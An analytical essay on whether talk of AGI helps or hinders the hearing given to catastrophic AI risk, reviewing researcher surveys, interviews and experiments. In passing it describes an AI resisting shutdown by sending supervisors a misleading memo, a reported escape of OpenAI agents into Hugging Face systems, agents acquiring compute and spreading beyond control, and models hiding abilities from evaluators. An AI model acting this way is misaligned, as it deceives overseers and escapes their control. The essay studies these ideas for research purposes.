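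The categories also separate fears that many people would group together. One respondent wrote that "AGI is approaching but we are not ready in terms of safety", which the coders gave as their example of an unspecified fear about safety. Another feared the "eventual disempowerment of humans" as AI systems become more capable and general. Disempowerment had its own category, although most definitions of existential risk include it. Existential risk, alignment and control, advanced AI, safety and disempowerment add up to 12%. This sum counts an answer twice if it falls in two categories, so the true share is between 4% (complete overlap) and 12% (no overlap).

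Some of those answers weren't about catastrophe. An engineer may worry about alignment because a bank's software could turn down the wrong customers. Even so, O'Donovan and colleagues combined four categories about how people use AI (malicious use, misuse, overuse and uncritical use) and reported that nearly 25% of answers mentioned at least one, but they made no similar group for AI that escapes control. That group might have been about half as large, which would have made a less striking headline than 3%.

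The largest category, malicious use, may also include fears of catastrophe. A terrorist who used AI to make a pandemic virus would cause mass death without any machine going rogue. The coders' example for this category is a respondent who worried about armed forces and greedy companies but was "not worried about super intelligent gone-rogue AI". Others may have had weapons in mind. Ananya Karanam, who did most of the coding, writes that few respondents gave specific cases of misuse, so nobody can tell how many feared a large disaster and how many feared smaller harms such as cheating in exams.

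*Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* answers "Our survey suggests not", but Karanam adds that the 3% figure for this concern "doesn't tell the full story". The share was about the same in universities and companies, and a larger group worried about controlling or aligning advanced AI. Karanam takes these results as a sign that the language of existential risk has spread from a Silicon Valley niche into the mainstream. The similar shares are evidence against the idea that only company employees have this concern, but they can't show that the language spread, because nobody had asked academics the same question ten years earlier.

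Another weakness in the coding is that O'Donovan and colleagues report no check of whether a second person would have sorted the answers the same way. Silva and Oduro at least measured how often their two models agreed. The boundary between "alignment and control" and "existential risk" looks especially open to disagreement, and moving 50 answers from one category to the other would change each share by more than a percentage point.

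### Researchers who expect AGI and researchers who don't

The most useful result for judging the effect of AGI talk compares the 51% of respondents who thought AGI was inevitable with the 24% who disagreed.

| Main worry | AGI inevitable | AGI not inevitable |
|---|---|---|
| Existential risk or alignment | 5% | 1% |
| Hype | 2% | 10% |
| Privacy | 5% | 2% |

If people in both groups were equally likely to write an answer, the top row represents about 95 of some 1,900 believers and nine of some 890 doubters. With groups this large, the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. It is also in the direction the premise explanation predicts, since people who accept AGI were more likely to put its dangers first. But about 19 in 20 believers named something else, so while accepting AGI may make it easier to fear a catastrophe, it wasn't enough to make that the main worry for most of them.

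The 5% in the top row may also be too low. O'Donovan and colleagues write "existential risk/alignment" without explaining whether 5% is the share who named at least one of the two worries or the share who named each. The second reading fits the overall totals better, since 3.4% of all respondents named existential risk and 4.0% named alignment. If only 5% of believers and 1% of doubters had named at least one, the undecided quarter of respondents would have to be much more worried than the believers to produce those totals, unless the two categories overlapped almost entirely. So the share of believers who named at least one could be well above 5%.

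Doubters named hype ten times as often as existential risk or alignment. One respondent complained that people overhype AI or see it as evil, "as if we lived in a sci-fi movie". This is close to the taint explanation, because the respondent treats the promise and the warning as parts of the same exaggeration. A reviewer with this opinion might well be impatient with a paper on extinction. But the survey didn't cover reviewing, and someone who dislikes hype can still judge a careful experiment fairly.

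Hype displacing other worries can explain very little of the gap, even though each person was asked for only one worry. If 10% of a group name hype instead of 2%, the share left for everything else falls from 98% to 90%. That would lower another worry's share from 5% to about 4.6%, not to 1%.

In companies, 7% of respondents complained about hype, compared with 4% elsewhere. Company employees may be more tired of hype than professors are because they work closer to the marketing, or they may worry that inflated promises will lead to another AI winter.

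O'Donovan and colleagues point out that their statistical test shows that the groups differ but not why. Belief in AGI could lead people to worry about losing control of it. Worry could also come first, if someone reads an alarming book about superintelligence and concludes that such machines must be on the way. Or something else could produce both, such as watching models improve quickly at one's own job. Believers named privacy more than twice as often as doubters, though expecting AGI is no obvious reason to worry about personal data. The two groups probably differ in other ways, perhaps in age, country or the kind of AI they work on, and those differences may explain some of the gaps in the table.

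Familiarity with the arguments may be one such difference. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Field surveyed AI experts and found that those least familiar with AI safety were also the least concerned about catastrophic risk. Field considers this gap in knowledge an important influence on how people assess the risk, but the influence could also run the other way, since worried people have more reason to read about safety. AI Impacts found no such pattern when it instead asked respondents how much they had thought about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Perhaps learning the technical arguments matters more than having thought about the subject in general. An experiment that taught the arguments to a random half of a group could test whether learning them makes people more concerned.

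### Hope and fear in the same people

Researchers who thought AGI inevitable more often named extinction or alignment as their main worry, but they were also more likely to want AI developed "as quickly as possible". According to Tech Brew, about 40% of the whole sample disagreed with that aim and 29% agreed, while those who thought AGI inevitable saw more benefits relative to risks.

Few believers feared extinction, and presumably most of those who wanted speed were not among them. O'Donovan and colleagues don't report how the worried believers answered the question about speed, though their data could show it. A researcher could also hold both views, for instance by accepting Wang's case for speeding up in order to solve the safety problems.

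Mixed feelings are common among AI scientists. O'Donovan and colleagues summarise a 2025 survey in which Bao, Calice and Brossard questioned 2,352 of them and statistically grouped those with similar patterns of answers. The largest group, 40.9%, were "ambivalent" scientists who saw both high risks and high benefits. Another 20.6% were positive, 28.8% were "ambiguous" and 9.5% were sceptical. Among the public, only 21.2% were ambivalent and 4.4% positive. About 8% of the invited scientists replied, so the sample has much the same weakness as UCL's.

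Researchers who are optimistic about AI may still worry about its risks. In the UCL survey, 87% of researchers thought that AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks, and only 9% thought the risks were greater, compared with 28% in a separate survey of the British public. Someone who expects AI to cure diseases but also gives it a 5% chance of ending civilisation might answer that the benefits are greater, depending on how they weigh the two. Bao and colleagues' "ambivalent" group would be indistinguishable from the rest of UCL's 87%.

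The AAAI survey has a similar problem. Asked to choose between designing AI systems "with an acceptable risk-benefit profile" and pursuing AGI directly, 77% chose the first and 23% the second. Teun van der Weij, who posted the results on LessWrong, took them to indicate a significant lack of consensus on AGI as the main goal. He is right, and the result suggests that Blili-Hamelin and colleagues are not alone in objecting to AGI as the field's north star. It is weaker evidence about concern over catastrophe, because few people would say they were against an acceptable level of risk. The first option would attract researchers who fear that AGI will kill everyone, researchers who think AGI is a fantasy, and engineers who want products that don't injure people.

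### Events since the summer of 2024

O'Donovan and colleagues published their paper in March 2026, but their respondents answered almost two years earlier. Tech Brew noted in April 2025 that the answers predated reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before they reply. In 2024, most researchers knew of AI escaping its operators only from arguments or films.

The escape of OpenAI's agents into Hugging Face's systems has since provided a real but limited case. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that OpenAI responded by pausing parts of its work on its most advanced models. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, then described in a personal essay how AI agents might earn money, buy their own computing power and spread across networks without human control. He considered a real loss of control entirely possible unless people act.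 A respondent who wrote "misinformation" in 2024 might give a different answer now. The escape may instead have reassured people, since OpenAI noticed it and no catastrophe followed.

In late 2025, 272 people chosen for their expertise in AI risks ranked those risks in a Delphi study (MIT Sloan). In this kind of study, participants answer the same questions over several rounds and can revise their estimates after seeing what the others said. They judged five of 24 categories of risk more than 10% likely to cause catastrophic outcomes even if society adopted practical safeguards over the next five years (University of Queensland, 2026). "Catastrophic" covered more than extinction, since the harms included financial damage and authoritarian takeover as well as physical harm. Because the study didn't draw a sample of machine-learning researchers, its estimates can't show whether the average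 computer-vision researcher has become more worried since 2024.

### What language researchers thought their colleagues believed

A researcher deciding whether to mention AGI in a paper has to guess what other people think of it. *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (2022) reports a survey of researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with human language and gave rise to chatbots. Respondents said whether they agreed with a series of disputed statements, then estimated how many of their colleagues would agree.

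Even before the release of ChatGPT, 58% of respondents agreed that AGI should be an important concern for NLP researchers, and 57% agreed that recent research had brought it closer in some significant way. Those who thought AGI important were more likely to see significant progress towards it (74%, compared with 37% of the rest). These responses show much more interest in AGI than the IJCAI proceedings of a few years earlier would suggest. The venue and the years differ, but the contrast fits Goertzel's account of researchers who kept their interest quiet.

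As a group, respondents also expected the field to be divided over AGI, and it was, so *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* calls the topic a "known controversy". So language researchers in 2022 were not, on the whole, keeping quiet in the mistaken belief that nobody shared their interest in AGI.

Researchers who know the field is divided could still have good reason not to mention AGI. Suppose a paper goes to three reviewers picked at random from a field in which 58% think AGI is an important concern. The chance that all three think so is about 20% (0.58 × 0.58 × 0.58), so about four times in five at least one reviewer will not. An author who wants all three to approve the paper has reason to leave out the term "AGI", even if most of the field shares the author's view that it is important. This would produce the pattern that the separation explanation predicts, even without any general hostility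 to AGI.

Thirty-six percent of respondents agreed that decisions by AI systems could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* considers this an underestimate of how many were seriously concerned about harm from AI. Someone can worry a great deal about lesser disasters and still reject a comparison with nuclear war. The 36% also doesn't contradict UCL's 3%, because finding a catastrophe plausible is a much lower bar than considering it one's greatest worry.

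About 23% of respondents agreed that AI could bring revolutionary change to society but did not agree that AGI should be an important concern. They made up more than half of everyone who rejected AGI's importance. *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* suggests that discussion of the large-scale effects of language research may not need to be "tied up in the AGI debate". These researchers already accepted that AI could have such effects, so a paper would not have needed to open by defending AGI to them.

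## Interviews, fieldwork and experiments: how AGI talk affects the hearing given to catastrophic risk

Interviewers can ask how a supervisor reacted when a researcher brought up catastrophic risk, and experimenters can vary the wording to test whether different words get a better reaction. A survey can show that a researcher privately takes the risk seriously, but not how others respond when the researcher talks about it.

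### How companies and universities receive the subject

In August and September 2025, Field and colleagues interviewed 25 researchers about AI that automates AI research. Seven worked at leading AI companies and four had previously worked at one. Nine were at universities (three professors, a postdoctoral fellow and five doctoral students), and the other five worked elsewhere in industry or at nonprofits. Twenty of the 25 placed automated AI research among the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Their most common reason, given in 18 interviews, was that it would speed up every other danger. In 17 interviews, the researcher feared that institutions would fall behind.

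The interviewees were mostly people close to the subject, so the figure of 20 out of 25 doesn't estimate opinion across the field. Field and colleagues invited 182 researchers. They found seven of the participants by searching for papers with phrases such as "intelligence explosion", and eight through conference workshops on subjects like self-improving models. The other ten came through personal contacts, including people recommended by earlier interviewees and people connected with MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers that also funded the study. The interviewers did ask for recommendations of people who might disagree, and 16 interviewees expressed some doubt about explosive growth. But the interviewers discussed intelligence explosions at length before asking how the risk compared with others, which may have made it seem larger.

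The interviews are more useful as evidence about working life. Every interviewee at a leading company said that staff regularly discussed AI improving itself and that the company encouraged these discussions. At universities, raising the subject could damage a researcher's reputation. One doctoral student said that people who raise it risk being thought "a bit of a crackpot", though the same ideas circulate freely in Silicon Valley. A professor described scepticism as part of academic culture, in which "if you're not criticizing, it means that you don't know enough".

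The most serious claim, that academics can't discuss these ideas without losing funding, came from a company researcher. None of the academics quoted in the paper reports losing a grant, so the claim is better evidence of what people in companies think of universities than of what funders do. The same researcher said that colleagues at AI companies discuss self-improvement even if they are "not believers in AGI", because their leaders encourage it. So colleagues can discuss the subject seriously without first agreeing about AGI.

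Interviewees offered several explanations for the divide. Company researchers had watched AI overcome one supposed obstacle after another, often before the public saw the results. Sceptics replied that companies answer to investors instead of reviewers, and so have reason to exaggerate. People who strongly believe in the technology also tend to leave universities for companies, so company researchers may be more likely to have arrived with their beliefs than to have formed them there. Measuring how much each explanation matters would require interviewing researchers before and after they changed jobs, not just once.

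Part of the divide may also be geographical. A professor in China said that people on Weibo, a Chinese social network, don't think an intelligence explosion is possible, and that Chinese AI companies mostly want useful products. European interviewees reported similar doubts. All the leading companies in the study had strong ties to Silicon Valley, so comparing companies with universities partly means comparing Silicon Valley with the rest of the world.

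### Milestones that had passed a year later

Field and colleagues also asked what evidence would change people's minds. Some interviewees named top scores in mathematics competitions or an AI system that trained a new model by itself. Others suggested 10,000 lines of correct code or a new training method that an AI had invented and tested.

The essay *What to Do When AI Builds Its Own Successor* (Field, August 2026) reports that some of these milestones had passed. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had announced models that matched top human performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad. An "AI Scientist" from the company Sakana had produced papers that passed peer review for a workshop, and the researcher Andrej Karpathy had built an agent that repeatedly changes its code, trains a model and keeps the changes that help. However, one interviewee had already mentioned the Olympiad result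 in 2025.

The measure interviewees cited most was METR's benchmark of the length of software tasks AI can complete. One company researcher expected that length to double every four months and reach 40 hours after about five more doublings. On that schedule, it would reach about 10 hours by September 2026 and 40 hours in the spring of 2027. GPT-6 Astra was slightly ahead of this schedule, at roughly 12 hours with a 50% success rate.

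Nobody has reported following up with the sceptics. A follow-up study would be cheap and informative, because the sceptics said in advance what would impress them. If those whose milestones have since been reached had become more willing to discuss the risk at work, and those whose milestones have not been reached had not, that would support the common-cause explanation. The only change of mind that Field reports is his own. He writes that the case for concern is harder to dismiss after 25 interviews. In the same essay, he says that the interviewees don't disagree about whether recursive improvement is possible, but in the original paper two of them clearly rejected the idea.

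### How researchers reacted to risk arguments in 2022

Vael Gates presented the arguments for catastrophic risk in person to 97 machine-learning researchers, whom Gates interviewed in February and March 2022, nine months before the release of ChatGPT. Ninety-two came from lists of submissions to NeurIPS or ICML, so the sample was closer to the ordinary researcher than Field's.

Gates first asked whether "very general capable systems", perhaps able to replace people in all current jobs, would ever exist. Gates then asked about an imaginary AI chief executive told to maximise profit without exploiting anyone. Gates argued that such a system might not do exactly what its designers intended, and that it might try to avoid being switched off, for instance by sending its supervisors a memo that left out important facts. Gates's published sample script doesn't use the term AGI, which the analysts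 added later as shorthand.

Three-quarters of the researchers said at some point that such systems would exist one day. Of the 97, 55 accepted the argument about designers' intentions, and the same number accepted the one about switching off. Researchers who thought such systems would never exist were less likely to accept either argument. Nearly all who accepted the arguments expected the systems to exist, but many others who expected this still rejected the arguments.

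People who accepted the argument about designers' intentions were about as likely to be interested in researching the problem as people who rejected it. Fifty people gave their opinion of the argument and said whether they would do such research. Of those who accepted it, 32% were interested or already doing the research, compared with 31% of those who rejected it. Gates often skipped the question about research with people who seemed frustrated, so the 31% probably describes the friendlier sceptics.

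Most of the interested researchers said they would need to learn more, or would want a specific research question or some incentive. Some of the others wanted to see the problem in current systems first. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* was a 2016 attempt to meet these demands, but six years later only 41% of Gates's interviewees had heard of AI alignment.

When Gates contacted participants again five to six months later, 51% said that the interview had had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15% said that it had led them to do something new at work. There was no comparison group, and some participants may have wanted to please the interviewer. One person also sorted most of the answers and knew who had given them. Still, the result suggests that many researchers had no settled opinion that a survey could measure, and that a patient conversation could change how seriously they took the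 subject.

Academics in Gates's sample were slightly more likely than industry researchers to accept both arguments, though the difference was well within the margin of error. The 2022 sample therefore didn't show the gap that Field and colleagues found three years later. The gap may have opened as the leading companies pulled ahead, but Gates's industry group came from companies of every size, so the two comparisons don't match closely.

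In a pilot study with Collin Burns, Gates showed several introductions to AI safety to 28 randomly selected authors from the main machine-learning conferences. These readers preferred technical pieces aimed at a machine-learning audience to philosophical ones. Some complained about speculation or the emphasis on existential risk. Machine-learning researchers had written most of the preferred pieces, so the readers may have been responding to the writers' standing as well as the content.

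### A community with its own forums and funders

People worried about catastrophe built their own community rather than just waiting for mainstream researchers to listen. In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) identified four activities that hold this community together: online forums and career advice, forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions.

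They illustrate the process with an imaginary computer science student who joins a campus group and reads *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom's book on the dangers of very capable machines. Online discussions persuade the student to pursue a career in reducing AI risk. The student then takes a job building language models at a technology company and reads safety papers on the community's forums in the evenings. Catastrophic risk is now a normal subject in the student's friendships, reading and work, regardless of how NeurIPS reviewers see it.

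Money helped to spread these ideas. In 2022 the Future Fund, the grant-making body of Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange FTX, committed large sums to causes that included AI risk. The fund dissolved when FTX went bankrupt that year, but the community kept growing. Ahmed and colleagues argue that evaluating the community's claims requires understanding the culture that produced them. This is reasonable as long as nobody treats the funding as a refutation of those claims. Goertzel also used conferences, sponsors and a journal to build the AGI community, and that community's growth is little evidence of whether AGI was possible.

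The safety community has hardly responded to this paper. When someone posted its abstract on the forum LessWrong, it got three comments, none of which discussed the argument. One reader complained that they couldn't find the main point.

Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes AI safety as a small social world in which funders, researchers and company employees are often friends or partners. The main funder of Transformer's publisher, Coefficient Giving, is also one of the largest funders of AI safety. David Krueger, who co-wrote the 2025 interview study, told Transformer that until quite recently most academics considered alignment research "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, compared their suspicion to how people feel about someone trying to recruit them to a religion. But Saphra also called safety a "super, super hot topic" in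 computer science departments, with no shortage of students.

Some of the isolation was voluntary. Krueger had earlier asked safety researchers outside universities why they didn't publish at machine-learning venues. They said that they already worked with everyone they wanted to reach, didn't know how to write such papers, or were too busy. None of these reasons involves reviewers' dislike of AGI.

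Some commenters under the Transformer article defended the community and called the criticism out of date. One wrote that organisations now recruit far beyond the old circle. Another wrote that most MATS scholars publish at a main conference, and that a British government grant programme for AI safety could fund only half the projects it wanted to. The comments give no publication figures, but the growth of safety papers at the main conferences is consistent with them. The second commenter conceded that the exceptions do research that academics don't find interesting, and gave Palisade Research as an example. Palisade is the nonprofit that collected researchers' warnings about extinction, so the research most directly concerned with catastrophic risk may still be the hardest to publish.

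Some alignment researchers plan to start a peer-reviewed journal. *An alignment journal coming soon* explains that conferences and existing journals serve part of the field but leave significant gaps. Like the AGI community's journal, the new journal may do little for authors' careers unless hiring committees respect it.

Critics of the AI industry also feel excluded. Tech Policy Press' *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* quotes the editors of the special issue of the journal *First Monday* that included Ahmed's paper. They believe that the wealth and ideology of a few industrialists limit what mainstream computer science can publish. The doctoral student who feared looking like a crackpot and the editors who object to corporate power might both be right, since reviewers who mostly want a proof or an experiment would have little patience with either subject.

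### Whether familiarity with the arguments goes with concern

The interviews suggest that many sceptics have never studied the arguments. Field's earlier survey, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, quantified this. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of them NeurIPS authors, and received 111 responses, two-thirds from academics. The survey defined AGI as AI that does research in science, technology, engineering and mathematics better than the best human scientists.

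Respondents rated how well they knew four ideas from safety research. One was "instrumental convergence", now the name for Omohundro's argument about machines that protect themselves. Only 21% knew it well or fairly well, and 63% had at most heard of it. People who knew the idea better were less likely to call catastrophic risks overstated, but the correlation was weak (−0.23), with familiarity accounting for only about 5% of the variation in answers. The gap looks wider on the question of whether we can always turn off an AI that behaves badly. Among people who knew about scalable oversight, 15% agreed that we can, compared with 41% of the rest.

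Besides the question of whether familiarity or concern came first, the safety specialists in the sample complicate the result. About ten of the 111 respondents were professional safety researchers, most of them recruited through the Cambridge fellowship that funded the survey. They knew the vocabulary and were far more concerned than the other respondents. They could account for much of a correlation as weak as −0.23, and Field doesn't report the correlation without them.

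The survey also shows that people can be concerned about catastrophic risks without expecting AGI soon. Before the reading exercise, 77% of respondents agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 42% agreed that AGI is "too far away to be worth worrying about". These add up to 119%, so if the same people answered both questions, at least 19% agreed with both. They may have had misuse in mind, or thought that someone ought to prepare early.

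Field then ran a small experiment and gave each person one of four texts at random. The texts were a summary of the problem by Stuart Russell, an older warning about technology by Bill Joy, a vivid scenario by Leopold Aschenbrenner, and a *WIRED* article about preventing the misuse of AI. The *WIRED* article did not discuss AGI or existential risk. People became slightly more concerned after reading, but Field found no significant differences in effect among the texts.

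This experiment comes closer than any other study to testing the effect of AGI vocabulary, but it can't isolate that effect because the texts also differed in author, subject and style. Only 87 people continued past the reading, about 22 per text, so the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about a full point or more on the five-point scale. No published experiment seems to have changed only the word "AGI".

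Commenting on the texts, one participant wrote that predicting steady leaps in computing power "smells strongly" of the reasoning in Ray Kurzweil's books. The participant was objecting partly to the argument's association with Kurzweil, as the taint explanation predicts, but also gave a substantive reason, that having as many transistors as the brain has neurons doesn't produce human-level intelligence.

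### Whether warnings of extinction crowd out other concerns

Some people oppose talk of extinction because they believe it distracts from harm AI is already doing. *Big bang, low bar* disputes a 2023 *Nature* editorial that called "fearmongering narratives about existential risks" unconstructive. It also quotes a *Washington Post* article that traced the concern to thought experiments "at the fringes of tech culture". If talk of extinction does distract from present harm, a reviewer who cares about discrimination has a reason to reject a paper on extinction, even if its experiments are good.

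Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 members of the public between February and June 2024. The first surveyed 3,000 Americans, the second 3,000 people split equally between Britain and the United States, and the third 4,800 Americans. Some participants saw five news headlines, with opening lines, about existential risks from AI. Others saw five about immediate harms or five about benefits, and a control group saw none. ChatGPT had rewritten all the headlines in the style of the *New York Times* to keep their style consistent across subjects. Participants then rated what AI could do, how likely various outcomes were and how much those outcomes would matter.

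The headlines about existential risk made people rate AI as more capable of causing an existential catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. They did not reduce ratings of AI's capability to cause immediate harm, which rose by 0.18 points in the first study. In every group, people considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

The only hint of distraction came in the second study, where the existential headlines lowered the rated impact of immediate harms by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale. Hoes and Gilardi had preregistered 69 hypotheses across the three studies, and with that many tests, three or four would pass the usual significance threshold by chance. After they corrected for this, the result fell just short of significance. In the larger third study, the rating rose by a statistically insignificant 0.11 points.

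The basic finding probably applies to researchers too, since they can also have two worries at once, but the size of the effect may differ. Most researchers have already heard the arguments in some form, so five headlines would probably affect them less. The experiment also measured concern immediately after a single reading, while researchers form opinions of a subject over years.

Distraction is a separate question for institutions, because they have to divide limited resources. ICML has room for only a fraction of the workshops proposed to it, so a workshop on one danger could take the place of a workshop on another. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) accepts Hoes and Gilardi's result as evidence against distraction in individuals, but notes that it leaves open what happens to institutional funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It also cites Domínguez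 Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential policy agendas can make documented harms less visible. Testing whether institutions are distracted in this way would take data on grants and programmes, such as whether a funder spends less on bias after it begins to support work on extinction.

Hoes, who ran the experiment, found that warnings of extinction do no harm to other causes, but still used dismissive language about the risk. Hoes's online post announcing the results contrasted current threats with "sci-fi doom". *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post on LessWrong, accepts the finding but calls that phrase inappropriate.

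### Testing the four explanations

On the premise explanation, people who accept very capable machines as a real prospect will listen more readily to warnings about them. Gates's interviews support this, as does the UCL survey, in which people who thought AGI inevitable more often put existential risk or alignment first. Someone who doubts that such machines are possible seems very unlikely to accept an argument about losing control of them. But Gates made that argument without relying on the term AGI, and company employees who don't believe in AGI still take part in serious discussions of self-improving AI, so the idea of a very capable machine seems to matter much more than the name. In Gates's sample, though, people who accepted the argument were no keener to work on the problem.

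There is plenty of ridicule in the interviews and comments, but hardly any of it is about the term "AGI". People compared the safety community to a religion, complained about extrapolated graphs, and thought the idea of an intelligence explosion eccentric. If taint were the main explanation, people would ridicule warnings that sound like hype, and the same warning would do worse with "AGI" in it. But a researcher who replaced "AGI" with "advanced AI" and kept the graphs and the references to LessWrong might get the same reaction. Taint is also evidently not strong enough to stop students from wanting to enter the field, or most of Field's respondents from saying that researchers should be concerned.

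Separation predicts that risk research will do best when it looks like ordinary machine learning. The preferences of the 28 readers in the pilot study fit this prediction, and so does the request for examples from current systems that researchers made to Gates. MATS scholars apparently get into the main conferences, while work like Palisade's does not. This is good evidence about how technical research gained entry, but it can't explain how a subject became acceptable without being made to look like ordinary machine learning. Company leaders now encourage staff to discuss AI improving itself, and some academic workshops have taken up the same subject under its old name.

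According to the common-cause explanation, more capable AI makes both AGI and catastrophe easier to take seriously. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) uses a version of it to answer critics who say that talk of extinction increases hype and investment. It suggests that ChatGPT brought in interest and money, which then increased concern about existential risk. Company researchers' accounts of watching old objections fail also fit this explanation. But academics can use most of the same models, often within months, and those in the interviews were still more sceptical. Many of Gates's participants also reported a lasting change of mind by about September 2022, before ChatGPT existed. Progress in AI probably explains much of the trend over time, but not why company researchers and academics, both well informed, reacted to it so differently.

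Two problems affect nearly all of this evidence. One is reverse causation. People who already fear a catastrophe may come to expect AGI because of that fear, and may learn its vocabulary from other frightened people.

The other problem is self-selection. People choose whether to join an AI company, whether to read about safety and whether to answer an email about it. Only about 14% of those whom Field and colleagues invited agreed to an interview, and about 10% responded to Field's survey. Organisations that train safety researchers funded both studies and helped find participants. These factors probably make the link between accepting AGI and worrying about catastrophe look stronger than it is among researchers in general.

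### An experiment with reviewers

An experimenter could avoid much of this by asking reviewers to score the same risk paper with and without AGI vocabulary. Suppose the paper describes a test for whether AI models hide their abilities from evaluators. The experimenter would write four versions of the introduction and conclusion, keeping the methods and results identical. One version would mention neither AGI nor catastrophe, one would mention only AGI, one would warn that future AI systems could escape human control and cause mass death, and one would present the same warning as a danger of AGI.

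Each reviewer would receive one version at random, since anyone who saw two would guess the purpose. Reviewers would give an overall score and separate scores for soundness and importance. Because the experiments are the same in every version, a lower average soundness score for the version with "AGI" would show that the word had affected reviewers' judgement.

| Explanation | What the scores should show |
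|---|---|
| Premise | The warning seems more important when the paper connects it with AGI |
| Taint | The same warning gets a lower score when the paper connects it with AGI |
| Separation | The version with neither AGI nor catastrophe scores highest |
| Common cause | Wording matters little, but evidence of recent progress raises scores for the warning |

To test the common-cause explanation, the experiment would also need half the reviewers to read a short factual account of what current models can do before the review, and the other half to read about something unrelated. The experimenter should also ask reviewers whether they expect AGI, but some weeks earlier, so that the question doesn't reveal the experiment's purpose. Another set of reviewers could score a paper unrelated to risk, with and without the word "AGI". If the word lowered those scores too, reviewers would be objecting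 to AGI talk in general and not to warnings in particular.

The experiment would need around 280 reviewers for an 80% chance of detecting a half-point effect of the word "AGI", if scores on a ten-point scale typically vary by about 1.5 points around the average. Finding out whether the word lowers a warning's score more than a neutral paper's would take about four times as many, or 1,100. At Field's response rate, that means some 11,000 invitations, roughly half as many as AI Impacts sent in 2023. Using several papers would be sensible, in case one is unusually persuasive.

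Random assignment would rule out reverse causation, because the experimenter, not the reviewer, would decide who reads about AGI. It would not remove self-selection entirely, since busy or hostile reviewers could still ignore the invitation. Reviewers in a study also don't have to fill a limited number of places or answer to colleagues. The published ICLR reviews come from real decisions, but nobody assigned the papers' wording at random. If the word "AGI" went with lower scores in both the experiment and the ICLR reviews, differences in the quality of the papers would no longer be a good explanation.
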